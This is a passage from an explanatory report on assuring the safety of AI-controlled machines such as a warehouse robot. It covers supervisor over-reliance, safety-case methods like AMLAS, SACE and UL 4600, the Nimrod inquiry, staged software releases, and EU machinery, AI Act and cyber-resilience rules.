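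Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people working on hard mazes over-relied on an AI less when its explanation made the answer easier to check. A highlighted route through a maze lets someone see at once whether it crosses a wall, but a fluent paragraph about why an aisle is clear gives a robot's supervisor nothing she can verify. A live depth image with the robot's planned path drawn on it would be more useful to her.

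People can also be made to think before they see the AI's advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested measures such as asking for a first answer or delaying the AI's. These reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the designs that helped most. Such measures would also be a poor choice for an emergency, because they take up time the person needs to respond.

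CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend exploring tools that explain AI decisions in industrial plants, but they say it is still unclear whether such tools are adequate for operational technology (OT).

### What a supervisor needs

The warehouse robot should stop by itself when it can no longer track its surroundings, and the supervisor should decide whether it may start again. This gives her minutes to decide instead of half a second. She also needs the authority to keep the robot parked without first justifying the lost orders to a manager, and enough staff to watch the other seven robots while she deals with this one.

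The supervisor's information has to come partly from outside the AI. At Natanz, the worm controlled what the operators' screens showed. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, for example by checking a machine's vibration. In the warehouse, the supervisor could look at a camera that the policy does not use, or walk to the aisle.

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera could detect where drivers were looking, but not whether they understood what they saw. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing its own, so the car could still brake automatically if the driver's attention lapsed.

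Supervisors need to practice handling failures, but a good system rarely fails. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. A warehouse could likewise stage faults with dummies in a closed aisle and count how many the supervisor catches. Without such tests, her record of correct decisions is weak evidence of how well she supervises. If the AI is right in 297 of 300 requests during a shift, she can approve all of them without looking and still be right 99% of the time.

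Plants can also rehearse manual operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) relays advice to test resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. A one-afternoon rehearsal will not show whether there are enough trained people for a third night shift, so a plant that claims it can run manually for 48 hours should at some point try it.

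## Building the safety case and keeping it valid

By now the warehouse's owner may have brake measurements, records of test stops, a proof about the speed-limit network and a count of the staged faults that the supervisor caught. The owner still needs a safety case, a written argument that other people can check, to connect this evidence to the conclusion that the robot is safe enough to work among packers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that standards and regulations already require such cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control.

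### The parts of a safety case

A small piece of the robot's case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path |
| Context | Dry floor, loads of up to 5 kilograms, at most 1.5 metres per second |
| Argument | The scanner detects a leg 1.7 metres away, and the robot needs less distance than that to react and brake |
| Evidence | 300 measured stops, the longest of them 0.58 metres |
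| Doubt | The brakes were new in all 300 stops |

Engineers call a doubt that could overturn part of the argument a defeater. The defeater in the table undermines the evidence, because worn brakes may need more distance to stop. A report that the same model had hit someone at another site would contradict the claim. A defeater can also cast doubt on the step from evidence to claim. For example, if a packer stands on a pallet, her legs may be above the scanner's laser plane, so the claim could be wrong even if every measurement is right.

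Many companies draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is at the top, narrower claims branch out below it, and evidence supports the lowest ones. A reviewer can see at once which claims have no support, but has to read the evidence to judge its quality.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York developed a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Engineers work through six stages while they develop the component, and return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem. Each stage also produces a section of the written argument.

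| Stage | What the engineers do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Work out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the component | Safety requirements for the component that don't mention machine learning |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable properties of the model | Performance and robustness requirements, and the results of checking them by expert review or simulation |
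| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements with a justification, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, validation results |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and choose one | The model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model or prove properties of it, independently of its developers | Verification results, and a log of the methods and of how the data stayed hidden from the developers |
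| 6. Deployment | Install the model on its real hardware and test the whole system | A log of the errors to expect, integration test results |

For the warehouse robot's person-detector, the requirement from stage 1 might be "report every person within 3 metres of the robot's path, in the correct position". The scanner already covers people who stand or walk, so the engineers could relax the detector's requirement for those people and concentrate on people who crouch or lean.

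Stage 2 is harder because it requires translating "every person" into numbers. In an example about a pedestrian crossing, Hawkins and colleagues require a position within 5 pixels of the true one and an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. These figures are only illustrations. Nobody has a general method for deriving them from an acceptable risk of injury, and Paterson and colleagues list precise metrics for such requirements among the open questions.

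The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures from ceiling cameras would not be relevant to a robot whose camera is at knee height. Completeness quickly becomes unmanageable. For a detector of 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and the engineers have to find the combinations with no data and explain why they don't matter. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

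A separate team collects the verification data and looks for realistic ways the model could fail. The developers must not see these data, because they could train a model to handle the particular images without improving on similar ones. Paterson and colleagues suggest adding more and more fog to the test images until the model no longer meets its requirement, then comparing that amount of fog with the amount expected in use. For the warehouse, the same test could use dust on the lens. This kind of test is more informative than a proof about tiny changes to pixels.

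In the deployment stage, the engineers record their assumptions about the hardware and surroundings. A robot's computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise weights, so the team has to repeat its tests on that computer. They must also design the system to tolerate the model's errors. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that falls short of 80% accuracy on some frames, so the car uses the majority result from several frames. Even if the detector were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, the majority of five frames would be right only 94% of the time, and errors in consecutive images are rarely independent.

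*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole method to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and lists the 34 pieces of safety evidence it produces. That is a lot of paperwork for one component, but some of it has clear uses. AMLAS also helped to assure a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. When doctors began using the system, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Because the safety case linked hazards to requirements, the team knew to go back to the hazard analysis in stage 1.

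AMLAS fits the robot's detector better than its policy. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say their work covers conventional networks, not generative models such as language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. AMLAS is still hard to apply to a vision-language-action model that follows open-ended instructions, because stage 2 requires a list of what the model must do. The robot's safety case should therefore depend on the policy as little as possible.

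### From the component to the whole robot

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the rest of the machine. York first issued it in 2022 and revised it in July 2026. Its eight stages address the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept for safe operation, safety requirements, design, failures the design introduces, operation outside the intended context, and verification.

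Engineers start by describing the operating domain in enough detail to expose hazards. For an office robot, "doors" is too vague, since a lidar may not detect a translucent door. Clear plastic curtains at a warehouse loading bay pose the same problem. The engineers then describe each hazardous scenario as a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, a robot approaches the loading bay, a packer is standing behind the curtain, and the robot decides to continue at full speed.

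Half of the top-level argument concerns what happens when the robot leaves its intended conditions. Many test reports leave this out, but if the case assumes a dry floor, the engineers have to show that the robot would recognise a wet one and show what it would do then.

SACE assumes an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", so someone else must decide how much risk the packers may face. Its top claim covers the system's entire working life, but its activities end before deployment. It also deals with one system at a time, but a fleet can create hazards of its own. For example, two robots could each back away from a packer correctly and together block her way out.

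### UL 4600 and learning assurance

American and European bodies use different approaches to obtain similar evidence. The American standard UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), focuses on the safety case itself. It requires a claim-based case and provides long lists of prompts, or topics the case should address. UL wrote the prompts for road vehicles but expected many to apply to other ground vehicles. A third edition in 2023 added autonomous trucks.

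Under the standard, the manufacturer chooses its claims and has to defend them. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe one way of testing. According to GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), which reproduces the scope, the requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, and design teams should add whatever the prompts leave out.

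The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on how developers make the model. Its approach, called learning assurance, is planned work to find and correct errors in the data and training, and to show that the model will perform adequately on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA draws the process as a W. In the first half, developers go down from requirements to data and training, then up through verification of the trained model. In the second half, they go down to convert the model to run on aircraft hardware, then up to verify it again, because conversion can change its behaviour.

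*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) noted that EASA's machine-learning guidance did not explicitly mention assurance cases, whereas a NASA report described them as the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems. EASA has since turned its guidance into a proposed regulation. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

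A fixed process is easier for a regulator to check, and it makes developers less likely to skip a step. However, they can complete every step and still build a detector that misses crouching workers, if nobody put crouching into the requirements. Under UL 4600, someone has to argue explicitly that the hazards are covered, but a skilled writer can make a weak argument look strong. The warehouse would benefit from combining the two approaches, with a safety case for the whole robot and a fixed process for producing the evidence for each learned component.

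### A short case for the warehouse robot

The top claim might be: *With policy version 4.2 and the standard gripper, the robot is acceptably safe when it carries closed boxes of up to 5 kilograms between marked shelves, at up to 1.5 metres per second on dry floors, among trained adults.* "Acceptably safe" would need to be defined, for example as fewer than one dangerous collision in ten million hours.

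| Subclaim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protective functions limit the hazards at run time | The scanner stops the robot whatever the policy computes, and the arm lowers a box only when a depth sensor finds the space below clear | Failure data for the scanner and brakes, 300 loaded stops on the warehouse floor, tests in which the policy's computer crashes or floods the network |
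| Perception is adequate in the operating domain | Beside open shelves, the robot stops for any unexpected solid object, whether or not the detector classes it as a person | 3,000 stops in front of crouching dummies without a failure, AMLAS records for the detector, a survey of how workers use the aisles |
| An attacker cannot defeat the protection | Nobody can change the scanner's settings without a physical key, and the robot refuses unsigned software | Attempts to install altered files, a six-week penetration test, a regular check of all installed software against published flaws |

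Doubt remains about how often a crouching worker leans into the robot's path. The 3,000 clean stops are enough to show a collision rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for this hazard only if that happens no more than once in 10,000 hours. Suppose the survey covered 2,000 hours and recorded no such case. By the 3/n bound, it could still happen up to 15 times in 10,000 hours, so the collision rate might be 15 times the limit.

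The owner can leave this doubt in the case and restrict the robot in the meantime. For example, the robot could drive at 0.3 metres per second beside open shelves until the survey has covered enough hours. An honestly written case will usually contain a few such doubts, each with a restriction that limits the danger and a deadline for resolving the doubt.

### How security evidence enters, and why it expires

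The first two subclaims depend on the third, because the braking and detection test results apply only while nobody has tampered with the robot. Each safety function therefore needs a supporting claim about who could alter, block or imitate it.

AMLAS covers security only partly. Hawkins and colleagues treat security as a safety requirement for the model only when it affects a safety-critical output, although they count deliberate manipulation among the bad inputs that a system must handle. Carmakers prepare a separate security assurance case, which the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 calls for. It has the same structure as a safety case, with claims such as "no message from outside the car can disable the brakes". *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found that the literature notably lacks quality checks for such cases,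 so a company could have one and still not know whether it is sound.

Engineers can measure brake wear and schedule the next test accordingly, but they can't predict when a researcher will publish an attack on a radio link. A safety case that relied on the security of a Unitree robot's Bluetooth link would have become invalid on the day in September 2025 when a flaw in that link became public.

Each piece of security evidence should have an expiry date and a list of events that invalidate it sooner. A penetration test might be valid for a year, or until someone changes the network. Software can check the robot's installed programs for newly published flaws every day. Evidence about a physical key switch stays valid longer, because an attacker has to be in the building to turn it. Designers who rely on such barriers where they can will have less evidence to renew.

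### The Nimrod criticism

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, objected to safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her main example was a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. Parts of this danger had existed since the Nimrod entered service in 1969, and later modifications made it worse. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence the year before the fire.

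Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave found that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

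Bias was only part of this failure. Much of the work was careless, and an equally careless team could have ruined a fault tree or a test programme. But the format made it easier to carry on this way, because the conclusion was there from the beginning and the team only had to fill in the support for it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment write them, and rename them "risk cases".

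### Independent review, defeaters and measured confidence

Outside reviewers have less reason to want the claim to be true. The Nimrod safety case had an outside reviewer, the defence company QinetiQ, which according to Haddon-Cave approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Independence therefore achieves little unless the reviewers have the time, knowledge and authority to reject a safety case. The warehouse could ask them for a record of what they tried to disprove, and pay them the same fee whether or not they approve the robot.

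Another answer is to build the search for defeaters into the method. In the early 2010s John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University proposed eliminative argumentation, in which confidence in a claim grows as engineers remove reasons to doubt it. For the claim "the robot stops before it touches a standing person", the team would list worn brakes, a dirty scanner window, a wet floor and a person on a pallet, then resolve each doubt or leave it open. This counters the bias because a team that lists no doubts has clearly not looked for them. But the team still has to think of the doubts, and people convinced that a machine is safe may list only those they can answer.

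Some researchers want to quantify the remaining doubt. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the robot's three subclaims, and the top claim needs all of them. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95³, or about 86%. Without that assumption, it could be as low as 85%, because the three doubts of 5% could add up. The calculation is useful because it shows that the top claim can be unconvincing even when each subclaim is fairly convincing.

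However, the 95% is a judgement, and calculating with it doesn't make it more reliable. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and found little evidence that any would work reliably for practising engineers. It seems safer to use such numbers to find the weakest branch of a case than to decide whether a robot may operate.

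### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

No controlled study appears to have compared accident rates with and without safety cases. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart and colleagues surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about what assurance cases achieve. They set out the claimed benefits and the evidence for and against each, but much of that evidence was experience and opinion.

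Accident records don't show whether safety cases prevent accidents. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations from 1992, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. A new regulator had recently taken over, and other rules and attitudes were also changing, so any later improvement could have several causes. Published trials of AMLAS show that engineers can apply it and that it helps them organise their work, but whether it reduces injuries is unknown.

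The best, though modest, argument for requiring a safety case is that it gives outsiders something specific to challenge, which a folder of test reports does not.

### What ends a case's validity

A safety case describes a robot, a workplace and a set of threats at a single point in time, and all three change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can cause a claim to lapse, including changes in hardware, software, calibration, tools, communication, human behaviour and the scope of the task. For the warehouse robot, the most common events might have these effects.

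| Event | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the network software | Scanner and brake tests, if they run on separate hardware | Signature and penetration tests |
| Retrained policy | Scanner and brake tests | Box-handling tests, and how often the scanner has to intervene |
| Drift, such as ageing lamps or new winter coats | Brake tests | Detector tests under the new conditions |
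| Newly published vulnerability | Physical tests, if nobody has altered the robot | Every claim that relied on the affected part being secure |
| New site | Tests of individual components | Everything that depends on the floor, light, layout, network or workers' habits |

Drift is the easiest change to miss because nobody decides to make it. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two ways of watching for it. Monitors on the robot compare its performance with the requirements and trigger a fallback when it falls short. People also need to check, less often, whether the requirements still suit the workplace. A monitor can measure how dark the aisle is, but it won't detect that the warehouse has started employing teenagers who behave differently from the adults considered in the safety case.

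Before making a deliberate change, engineers carry out an impact analysis. They start at the part that will change and follow its links through the argument to find each claim that depends on it. Suppose the policy drives too close to someone once in 100 hours, and the scanner and brakes fail on one such occasion in 100,000. Together they allow

0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

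If a retrained policy drives too close five times as often, the rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷, even though the scanner and brakes work as well as before. The engineers don't have to retest the scanner, but they must measure how often the new policy relies on it.

### Releasing a change in stages

They can start with a shadow deployment, where the new policy computes movements during normal work but the old one still drives. This exposes obvious mistakes without risk, but it can't show how people would react to the new policy's driving, since they see only the old one's. The next step might be one robot in an empty aisle, followed by ten robots among packers and then the whole fleet.

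The stages need a stopping rule based on scanner stops, which are frequent enough to use, because injuries are far too rare. If ten robots run for 100 hours each, the old policy would cause about ten stops. The owner could halt the release at 20 stops, which a policy with the old stop rate would reach in fewer than one in 200 trials. A policy that caused stops five times as often would cause about 50 and almost certainly fail. One that caused them twice as often would still pass nearly half the time, so the owner should keep counting after the full release.

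In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. The update disrupted airlines and hospitals, and Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within 90 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

A robot should keep its previous software in a separate part of its memory and be able to restart from it without using the new version. Rolling back to it can conflict with security, however. If version 4.3 closed a hole that attackers are using, going back to 4.2 reopens it. The owner could allow rollback only to versions on an approved list and only with a physical key. When neither version is acceptable, the robot has to stay parked.

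### Plans approved in advance

Repeating the whole approval every time a model is retrained would be slow enough to discourage useful corrections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

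The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. A change that goes beyond the plan may need a new submission.

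An assessor could agree a similar plan with the robot's manufacturer. The plan might allow retraining on new types of closed box up to 5 kilograms, provided that the sensors, speed limit and operating domain stay the same and the new policy passes every stage of the release. It would not cover carrying knives or working in a second warehouse. Security patches need a separate, faster process, with a short list of tests to run before the robot returns to work.

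Repeated approval tests give unsafe versions more chances to pass. If a company trains 14 unsafe versions over two years and each has a 5% chance of passing, as a test at the 95% level allows, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Using the same test images every time makes this worse, because developers gradually learn what passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, require fresh verification data, and count the failed versions as well as the one the company wants to release.

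## What laws, standards and regulators require before AI may act

Whether an outside assessor reads the warehouse robot's safety case depends largely on where the manufacturer sells the robot and what its AI does.

Laws are binding, and authorities can order a product off the market if it breaks them. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law makes them compulsory. In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal), authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following advice creates no such presumption, although a court may ask after an accident why a company ignored it.

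Three EU laws could apply to the robot. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with software or network connections. The AI Act regulates high-risk AI, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed how the Act treats machines.

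Carmakers in many countries follow UN regulations, and EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, approves aircraft in Europe. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218:2025. In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and agencies from five other countries published advice on AI in industrial plants.

| Regime | What someone must show | Who checks | How security enters | After a change |
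|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation (law) | The machine meets health and safety requirements | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some listed products | Protection of safety-critical software and controls | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| Cyber Resilience Act (law) | The product is secure by design and has no known exploitable flaws | Usually the manufacturer | It is the law's whole subject | Security updates and reports of exploited flaws |
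| AI Act, for critical infrastructure (law) | Risk management, suitable data, human oversight, accuracy | Usually the provider | Resistance to attacks on data and models | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| UN R155 and R156 (law where countries apply them) | The carmaker manages cyber risks and updates | An approval authority | A cybersecurity management system | The authority may have to extend the approval |
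| EU aviation (law, with AI rules still in preparation) | Evidence that grows with the AI's role and the severity of a failure | EASA | Part of the safety approval | Major changes need approval |
| ISO 10218:2025 (standard) | The robot and its installation meet detailed safety requirements | Whoever the law or contract names | Threats that could affect safety | The integrator reassesses the installation |
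| 2025 guidance on AI in plants (advice) | The AI suits the task and the plant can run without it | The plant's owner | Protection of the AI, its data and its connections | Repeated testing and validation |

The rules differ most in who approves the product. Most machine makers may approve their own products, but carmakers in Europe and aircraft makers need an authority's approval first. None of the three EU laws sets a maximum injury rate for a robot, so the manufacturer has to justify a figure, such as one dangerous collision in ten million hours.

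### The robot under the Machinery Regulation

The manufacturer must eliminate hazards where it can, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. An autonomous mobile machine, such as the warehouse robot, must work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. It must not drop anything it holds, including the box above a packer's head. The instructions must describe where the robot may travel and work.

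The law also limits what a remote supervisor can do. Through the supervisory function, she may only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while she can see its working area and its protective devices are operational. The robot must not be able to run when this function is inactive. Even when she gives an order, the robot's own control system must still perform the safety functions, so her stop button cannot replace the scanner. A supervisor in charge of eight robots also needs "a complete and accurate view" of each one's operation, which a wall of small camera feeds may not provide.

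The European Union requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Connecting another device, such as a maintenance laptop, must not create a hazard. The robot must identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of any intervention in that software. It must also keep a log of each version of its safety software for five years after the version is uploaded. Investigators could use the log to establish which version was running when a robot hit someone, provided that no intruder had altered it.

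"Reasonably foreseeable" does not specify how capable an attacker the robot must withstand. A manufacturer could hardly call a Bluetooth attack unforeseeable after the published flaws in Unitree's robots, but it is less clear whether a new attack on a vision-language-action model would count as foreseeable. A buyer could set a more definite requirement by writing a target security level from IEC 62443 into the contract.

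If the state of the art makes an objective of the requirements impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. For example, a manufacturer might argue that no detector can recognise every crouching worker. An assessor could reply that a slower robot or a fenced aisle would protect workers without having to detect them.

Under the law, a physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. A planned retraining of the robot's policy would therefore not count, even if the new version drove too close to people five times as often. The manufacturer would still have to keep the robot within the law's safety requirements, but would not automatically have to repeat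 the whole assessment. This makes the manufacturer's own change plan more important than the legal test for substantial modification.

### What counts as "self-evolving"

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the EU's machinery regulation, explains that an outside check is compulsory for six categories of product. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. A mobile robot with a conventional scanner is not on the regulation's list of machines that need special procedures, so its manufacturer can check the design itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

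A notified body, an organisation authorised by a government to assess products, must examine these. If a machine has a built-in learned system, the compulsory check covers only that system. For example, if a camera and a learned person-detector replaced the scanner, the notified body would examine the detector but not the gripper or the battery.

The law does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector whose weights never change after sale. Intertek, a testing company, argues in *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* that a model with fixed parameters may still qualify if training has enabled it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from this broad reading. A narrow reading that excludes such models fits the wording better, because a program that does not change does not evolve in any ordinary sense.

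The purpose of the list gives some support to the broad reading. The Commission must put a product with a serious inherent risk on the compulsory list if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both problems affect frozen networks too. The Commission's guide to the law might settle the question, but IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, says the published chapters are drafts that may still change.

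The answer matters most for detectors that a robot maker builds in. A separately sold device that detects people is on a second list, and its manufacturer may check its own work only if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Without such standards for learned detectors, the manufacturer would seem to need a notified body to check the device under either reading. Under the narrow reading, a frozen detector inside the robot would not need that check, although it would protect the same packer.

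### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Under a European Union amendment, only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to machines with a high-risk learned safety component. Without the amendment, these machines would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's full set of requirements. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

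*EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, an article from the IoT M2M Council, a trade body, presents the change as a way to avoid certifying a machine twice. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to the amendment, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The law intends this, but nobody can yet compare the old protection with the new. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

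A manufacturer could therefore sell a learned person-detector under the Machinery Regulation for up to 18 months after January 2027 before the additional AI requirements apply. The existing safety requirements still apply in full, but EUROGIP reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available under that regulation. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act once these exist. Until then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base the risk assessment on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology.

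The robot's steering policy would probably not be classed as high-risk if the conventional scanner remains. The amended AI Act's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, but includes AI whose malfunction would endanger people. A policy that drives a robot among packers might well fit that definition. However, AI in a machine is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment, which it does not for this robot.

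The AI Act will still apply directly to AI safety components in critical infrastructure, including water supply, from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives traffic management as another example. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same model without meeting the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. Existing plants therefore avoid having to replace systems suddenly, but suppliers have a reason to postpone improvements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

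### Security duties after the sale

The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that continue throughout a product's use. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer must assess security risks, sell the product in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates for a stated support period. That period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A manufacturer would struggle to show that its robots meet these rules if every unit accepts the same built-in key.

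The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The duty does not cover a flaw that a researcher has found but nobody has exploited, so a warehouse cannot treat the absence of a report as evidence that its robots have no serious flaws.

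Manufacturers can probably check the warehouse robot's compliance themselves, because the act reserves stricter procedures for listed categories such as firewalls. The act also requires them to separate security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible. The warehouse could then patch the radio software without installing a retrained policy, and would need much less safety testing after the update.

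Because the two laws take effect at different times, a robot sold in mid-2027 must resist foreseeable attacks that could cause a hazard, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require its manufacturer to keep supplying security updates. A buyer can get a commitment to updates by putting a support period in the contract.

The amendment also lets a high-risk AI system that meets specified conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This avoids a second assessment, but the assessor still needs to test the system against attacks such as printed patches and poisoned data, which an ordinary search for software flaws would miss.

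### Advice for industrial plants

The 2025 guidance comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It does not bind plant owners. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how it suits operational technology (OT), establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to first consider whether an established technology would meet the need. In one fictional example, an owner wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The AI must also use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth and rarely raise false alarms. Setting such limits beforehand makes it easier to reject a system that saves money but overloads operators.

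If the AI fails, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should decide in advance what thresholds trigger this switch and how to bypass or replace the AI. For example, if AI adjusts the chlorine dose at a waterworks, a conventional controller could take over when the AI's output leaves an approved range or stops arriving. The controller would set the dose by a fixed rule based on water flow. Staff would have to rehearse the switch.

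The agencies also recommend sending data out of the OT network without giving the AI system a permanent connection back in. An AI service that predicts pump failures could then receive vibration readings but not command the pumps, even if an intruder took over the service.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can fabricate plausible information. This statement appears under reliability in a table of risks and is not a legal ban. It also does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance records, as long as operators do not start using the summary to decide whether a vessel is safe to open.

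For AI that controls equipment, the agencies want people to stay involved in decisions, but this protects only against hazards that develop slowly. They also recommend safety thresholds and alternative sensors, which can work even if the operator notices nothing.

### Standards for robots and learned safety functions

In 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 its installation and use. The new edition includes material from ISO/TS 15066, the source of the protective-distance formula, and adds requirements for security threats that could affect safety. It refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because the safety of an arm depends partly on what it holds, such as a sponge or a knife.

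The warehouse robot's moving base must also comply with ISO 3691-4, a standard for driverless industrial trucks, which requires a person-detection function that meets Performance Level d. That level allows the same rate of dangerous failures as SIL 2. A conventional scanner can meet this requirement with established methods, but neither standard explains how to prove that a learned policy will choose safe movements.

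Humanoids fit the existing standards poorly because they can fall when they lose power. ISO has begun work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Meanwhile, manufacturers in the EU have to work from general requirements. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to cut power to the motors concerned after a normal stop, which could make a standing humanoid collapse. The regulation also permits an operational stop that keeps the power on, if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The manufacturer would have to show that the robot can stay upright safely during such a stop.

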